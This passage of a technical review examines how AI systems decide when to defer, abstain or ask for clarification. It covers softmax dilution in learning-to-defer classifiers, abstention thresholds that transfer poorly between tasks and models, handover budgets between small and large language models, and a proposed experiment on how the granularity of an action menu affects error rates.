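The softmax gives "defer" a probability of only 0.5 when the expert is perfect, and 0.47 when the expert is right 90% of the time. To recover w, the probability that the expert is right, the developer divides the probability of "defer" by the total probability of the classes. This ratio can exceed 1. In a simulation with ten classes of photographs and an expert who was good at five of them, it did so in 39.4% of test cases. Even with the estimates capped at 1, the calibration error was 7.58%.

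The ideal probability doesn't depend on the number of classes, so a network retrained on a larger set of options could in principle avoid dilution. Adding options without retraining can dilute the estimate. If the new options have as much total weight as the old ones, the estimate of w drops from 0.9 to 0.45, even though the expert is as good as before.

Verma and Nalisnick address this by training each output as a separate yes/no classifier, an approach known as one-versus-all. The probability of "defer" is then 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit for "defer", so it can't exceed 1 and doesn't depend on the other logits. The calibration error fell to 3.01%, and accuracy was comparable or better. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) traces the fault to the training loss, which treats "defer" like any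 other class, and constructs an asymmetric softmax that gives valid probabilities.

Separate outputs don't guarantee that the classifier estimates acceptability, because the one-versus-all loss counts one class as right in each example and all the others as wrong. If half the office staff reply to invoice requests and the other half forward them, both outputs are trained towards 0.5. To output 0.96 for each, the network needs examples in which someone has marked every acceptable action, or at least judged the proposed one.

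Including a penalty for asking can also make the learned probabilities depend on the number of options again. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that building this penalty into the training loss flattens the class probabilities the network learns, more so as the number of classes grows. The flattening makes the classifier more likely to confuse the best class with another. One published remedy accounts for the penalty after training instead.

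### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

Many commercial language models return only text, so a developer can't see their probabilities or inspect their internal state. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gets two numbers from such a model using only the prompt. Before acting, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (one correct interpretation) through 0.5 (the user probably has a preference they didn't state) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the rating is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. After choosing an action, it states its confidence that the action will help complete the task.

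The prompt has the agent consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. That question distinguishes the obstacle case from the two-bin case, so the first number could in principle stay low when several actions are equally good.

Matsnev tested the method with five language models on simulated online shopping and household tasks. He made half of the requests vague, for example by removing the colour of a product or the place where an object belonged. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five models. F1 combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of vague requests that prompted a question. The last row follows from half of the requests being vague.

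| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helped, but not enough for the agents to know reliably when to ask. They decided correctly whether to ask in 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks, where random guessing would be right in 50%. The best threshold also varied between models. On household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

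The stated confidence in the action was too high in every test, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1. Some of its apparent ability to predict failure came from episode length. On the standard household tasks, the geometric mean of the stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. When Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94, because failed episodes were longer and the geometric mean of random numbers tends to fall as more are included.

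Asking for more ratings may also make the agent worse at its task. Average success across all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with the two ratings. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1 on simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that agents that failed only with the longer prompt often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action.

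## Do deferral thresholds transfer in practice?

Matsnev's tests showed that a threshold that suits one language model can fail with another on the same tasks. Other researchers who moved a threshold to a new dataset or task often found that it performed worse, sometimes much worse. But the subject matter, the difficulty and the available options usually changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from granularity.

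### One threshold, two databases

For each column in one database, a schema-matching program looks for the column in another that holds the same data. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram, 2026) uses a language model to rate the candidate columns. Its confidence score combines this rating with a measure of how similar the two columns are. If the best candidate scores below a threshold, the program reports that the column has no match.

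Two of their tasks include columns that have no correct match. One maps hospital records to a standard medical database and has 153 columns with a match and 112 without. The other moves a company's business software to a new system and has 379 columns with a match and 698 without. The researchers chose a threshold on one task and used it on the other. They measured results with F1, which weighs correct matches against wrong answers and missed matches.

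| Task | F1, never abstaining | F1, other task's threshold | F1, task's own best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 53.2 | 49.2 (at 0.65) | 67.9 (at 0.45) |
| Business software | 51.7 | 81.0 (at 0.45) | 93.4 (at 0.65) |

The threshold taken from another task did worse than no threshold on the hospital records. On the business software, it achieved about 70% of the gain from that task's own threshold.

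The best thresholds could differ even if granularity had no effect, because the threshold that maximizes F1 depends on how accurate the system is. Let q be the probability that the proposed match is right, m the probability that the column has any match, and F the best F1 the system can reach. Answering adds 2q to the numerator of F1 and 1 + q − m to the denominator, so it helps when

2q > F(1 + q − m).

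Since m is at least q, this always holds when q is above F/2. The F1 values in the last column give an F/2 of 0.47 for the business software and 0.34 for the hospital records. The program found the right column for 98.9% of the business columns that had a match, so q and m are almost equal there and the best threshold on q is close to 0.47. It found the right column for only 62.7% of the hospital columns that had a match, and the best threshold there is at most 0.34. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore need a lower threshold on the hospital records.

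The menus also differed in size, with 427 columns in the medical database and 951 in the new business system, so this comparison can't separate the effect of menu size from that of the difference in accuracy.

Another part of the study changes the list of candidates for the same column. The program can search either the whole target database or mainly one table selected in advance. For a column containing a customer's home currency, the restricted search found the right answer with a confidence of 0.699. The full search returned a column of the same name in another table, with a confidence of 0.726. A threshold of 0.71 would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. Adding candidates raised confidence here instead of diluting it, because their scores don't have to sum to 1.

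Another threshold in the same program, which decides when the first result is doubtful enough to search additional tables, transferred better. When Kirlik and colleagues fitted this threshold on some groups of databases and tested it on others, it raised the share of columns matched to a correct table by 3.3 percentage points, with 6% more model calls. Searching the additional tables every time raised the share by 3.9 points but needed 39% more calls. A misplaced threshold does less damage here because an unnecessary search takes little compute and is usually harmless.

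### Moving a cutoff between question sets

A threshold can also fail to transfer when the score doesn't depend on a menu. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four open language models on TriviaQA and on PopQA, a question set whose subjects range from obscure to popular. Each model answered every question and then judged, in a separate chat, whether its answer was correct. Moon used labelled questions to convert the model's probability of "correct" into an estimated chance of being right, and accepted only answers with an estimate above 0.75. If the estimates were accurate, at most 25% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

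| Questions used for calibration | Questions used for testing | Share answered | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets | Both sets, different questions | 17% | 18% |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 29% | about 48% |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 11% | about 11% |

The last two error rates follow from Moon's scoring rule, in which the gain over never answering equals the share of questions answered times the difference between accuracy and the threshold. With calibration on TriviaQA, the models answered so many PopQA questions wrong that they would have scored better by never answering.

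The judgment always has two options, so a difference in menu length can't explain the failure. The two sets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so calibrating on the wrong set changes how many answers pass the cutoff but not which ones rank highest. A yes/no estimate of acceptability can therefore avoid the distortions caused by the menu of options and still need new labelled examples for each kind of task.

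Developers sometimes write a threshold into the instructions instead of applying it to a score. Moon told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated value. With the value set at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the abstention rate to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 points. A different line that only asked for short replies lowered abstention to 9%, which suggests that naming the option matters more than restricting the format.

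Training made the stated threshold matter more, but unreliably. Moon trained one model on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A second model, trained on four thresholds, correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, both models answered about 93% of questions at 0.75. The questions and the stated threshold hadn't changed, so this comparison isolates the effect of wording, but it doesn't test granularity.

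### Setting a threshold from a handover budget

Another approach fixes how often the system hands over a decision. Piatrashyn and colleagues use it in ReDAct, where a small language model hands doubtful steps to a larger one, not to a human. They set the threshold as follows:

1. Run the small model alone for 100 episodes and record the uncertainty score of every action.
2. Choose a target number of handovers per episode, here five.
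3. Try each recorded score as a threshold and keep the one that would have produced closest to five handovers per episode on average.

The table shows results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. The uncertainty score is the average surprisal of the action's tokens. In the grid world, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the number of large-model calls per episode.

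| Method | Household tasks | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% / 0 | 85.5% / 0 |
| Handover at random steps | 77.0% / 3.7 | 93.0% / 4.5 |
| Handover by average surprisal | 80.8% / 3.6 | 95.0% / 3.5 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% / 24.7 | 99.0% / 19.1 |

On the household tasks, combining the small and large models matched the large model alone with about a seventh of its calls. But random handovers produced about 70% of the improvement over the small model. Using the confidence score added the remaining 3.8 points, and the standard deviations of the two success rates are 1.1 and 2.6 points. In the grid world, handovers based on the score did slightly better than random ones with a fifth fewer calls.

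Even the handover rate did not transfer exactly. Across all combinations of models and scores, the household agents made 2.9 to 3.7 handovers per episode instead of five. Piatrashyn and colleagues point out that calibration runs use only the small model, whereas in real use the large model's actions change what happens next. The random method also made fewer than five handovers per episode. It hands over each step with a fixed probability, so its shortfall must come from shorter episodes.

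### Why a fixed handover rate does not fix the error rate

The 100 calibration episodes contain 2,411 steps, of which 856 were unhelpful. Five handovers per episode cover 500 steps. Even if the score picked out only unhelpful steps, 356 of the remaining 1,911 steps, or 19%, would still be unhelpful. In an environment where 10% of steps were unhelpful, the same budget could cover all of them. So the same handover rate can leave very different error rates, even with a perfect score.

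Error rates at the same abstention rate can differ widely between sets of mathematics problems. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that reads a language model's internal state at every token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops writing when the estimate falls below a threshold. When it abstained on 90% of grade-school problems, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 each got 1% of the remaining answers wrong. At the same abstention rate on competition problems, Phi-3 got 36% wrong and Qwen2.5 got 9% wrong.

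Davidov and colleagues also tested how well their thresholds carried over to new data. They repeatedly split each test set into random halves, chose a threshold on one half to reach a target abstention rate, and applied it to the other. The achieved rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 points on average. This is a good result for controlling the workload, but the test didn't measure the error rate, and both halves contained the same kind of problem.

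The researchers then transferred the estimating network between grade-school and competition problems, keeping the thresholds calibrated on its original dataset. It still selected correct answers better than every alternative method. The comparison reports accuracy at each abstention rate, so it shows that the ranking transferred, but not that a given threshold kept the same error rate. Longer solutions give the estimate more chances to fall below a fixed threshold, so a threshold set on short solutions could stop too many long ones.

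A handover budget corrects one effect of granularity. If a designer divides every action into five equally likely versions, every entropy rises by ln 5. A threshold recalibrated to the same budget rises by the same amount, so the system hands over the same steps as before. The correction doesn't work when the number of available commands varies from step to step within a task, as it does in the household simulation. There, dilution would shift handovers towards steps with many commands, even if mistakes were no more common at those steps.

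### When the error rate depends on how the work is divided

How researchers count errors can also make a threshold appear to transfer well or badly. In their work on long texts, Goren and colleagues include a procedure that chooses a confidence threshold to meet a target error rate with high probability. The confidences in separate claims don't have to sum to 1, but the error rate still depends on how finely the method divides the text, because it is the share of claims without supporting evidence.

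If a text contains ten claims and one is false, its error rate is 10%. If another model splits each of the nine true claims in two, the error rate falls to 1/19, or about 5%. A developer who moves a threshold from one way of dividing a text to another could therefore see the error rate roughly double or halve, although the text is the same. The same applies to agents when one system counts "pay the invoice" as a single action and another counts each click.

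### Testing handover signals in agents

For agents, one threshold also has to work at different stages of the same task. Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol, the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error, that compares confidence with results at chosen points along a run instead of only at the end. Suppose runs succeed 90% of the time when the agent reports a confidence of 0.8 early and 70% of the time when it reports 0.8 late. With equal numbers of both, the pooled success rate is 80% and the pooled calibration error is zero. A threshold of 0.8 would still let through three times as many failures late in the task as early on, so the late overconfidence mentioned earlier matters for deferral.

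They also describe an analysis of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, in which Oh and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty about the agent's own actions from uncertainty about how tools and users will respond. The distinction matters for thresholds on action probabilities because an agent can be certain which question to ask a customer but not what the customer will reply. A threshold tuned on tasks with predictable tools may therefore be too lenient for conversations with unpredictable people, even if the agent has the same actions in both.

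Handovers can also come too late. In ReDAct's household tasks, most came late in the episode, which Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute to the small model becoming more uncertain as it gets further into a bad plan. An uncertainty score that rises this way can predict failure well but trigger a handover only after it could have helped. Random handovers are therefore a demanding baseline, because they are spread evenly over the episode. A study that compared its signal only with the small model alone would overstate the signal's benefit.

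Researchers also have to decide what counts as asking. In Moon's tests, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and a language model grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions. For one exploratory model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a search for typical phrases found 1%. An email agent that writes "it is unclear which invoice the supplier means" and stops has avoided a mistake, but a manager will find out only if the software recognizes the reply as a request for help.

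### An experiment that would isolate granularity

None of these studies keeps the tasks the same, changes only the action menu, and reports the error rate at a threshold fixed in advance. Some experiments described earlier come close. Kissling and colleagues shortened the lists of answers for the same facts, and two other groups added paraphrases to otherwise identical menus. But they reported probabilities, accuracy or calibration error, which don't show how a fixed deferral threshold would have performed.

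A direct test could use the four menu changes from the email example:

1. Collect several thousand decisions and have the responsible people mark every acceptable action, not only the best one.
2. On half of the decisions, with the original menu, choose a threshold for each confidence score that gives a 5% error rate when acting.
3. On the other half, keep these thresholds and run five versions of each decision: the original menu, one with irrelevant options added, one with a duplicate of the best action, one with every action divided more finely, and one with another equally good action.
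4. For each score and version, report the error rate when acting, the autonomy rate, and the error rate the policy would have if it never asked.

The last of these measurements distinguishes distortion from a justified fall in confidence, since a longer menu can also make the policy less accurate, as it did for Laya-421M. Using the same decisions in all five versions allows this comparison case by case.

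The error rate when acting could be misleading without the autonomy rate, the share of decisions in which the agent acts without deferring. Suppose a menu has four actions, the best one and three equally likely rivals. The best action has a calibrated probability of 0.99 in half of the decisions and 0.96 in the other half. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent always acts and errs in 2.5% of cases. Adding two irrelevant options, each with the same logit as a rival, lowers the probabilities to 0.983 and 0.935. The agent now acts in only half of the cases, and its error rate when acting drops to 1%. The rate fell only because the agent now defers on decisions that met the threshold before, but a reader who saw only the error rate might conclude that the longer menu had made the agent safer.

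The test would also need a version that adds the same amount of text to the prompt without adding options, since Moon's results show how strongly a single line can affect abstention. To measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about 1,800 decisions on which the agent acted.

Researchers could compare the effect of the action menu with that of the task by running two tasks with two menus each and using the threshold from the first task's short menu in all four conditions. The table gives invented error rates for when the policy acts instead of deferring.

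| Task | Short menu | Long menu |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 5% | 8% |
| Complaints | 15% | 20% |

Here the longer menu adds 3 to 5 percentage points to the error rate, and the change of task adds 10 to 12. Comparing only short-menu invoices with long-menu complaints would show the error rate quadrupling, but not how much of the increase came from the menu. The schema-matching comparison has the same limitation because its two tasks used different target databases.
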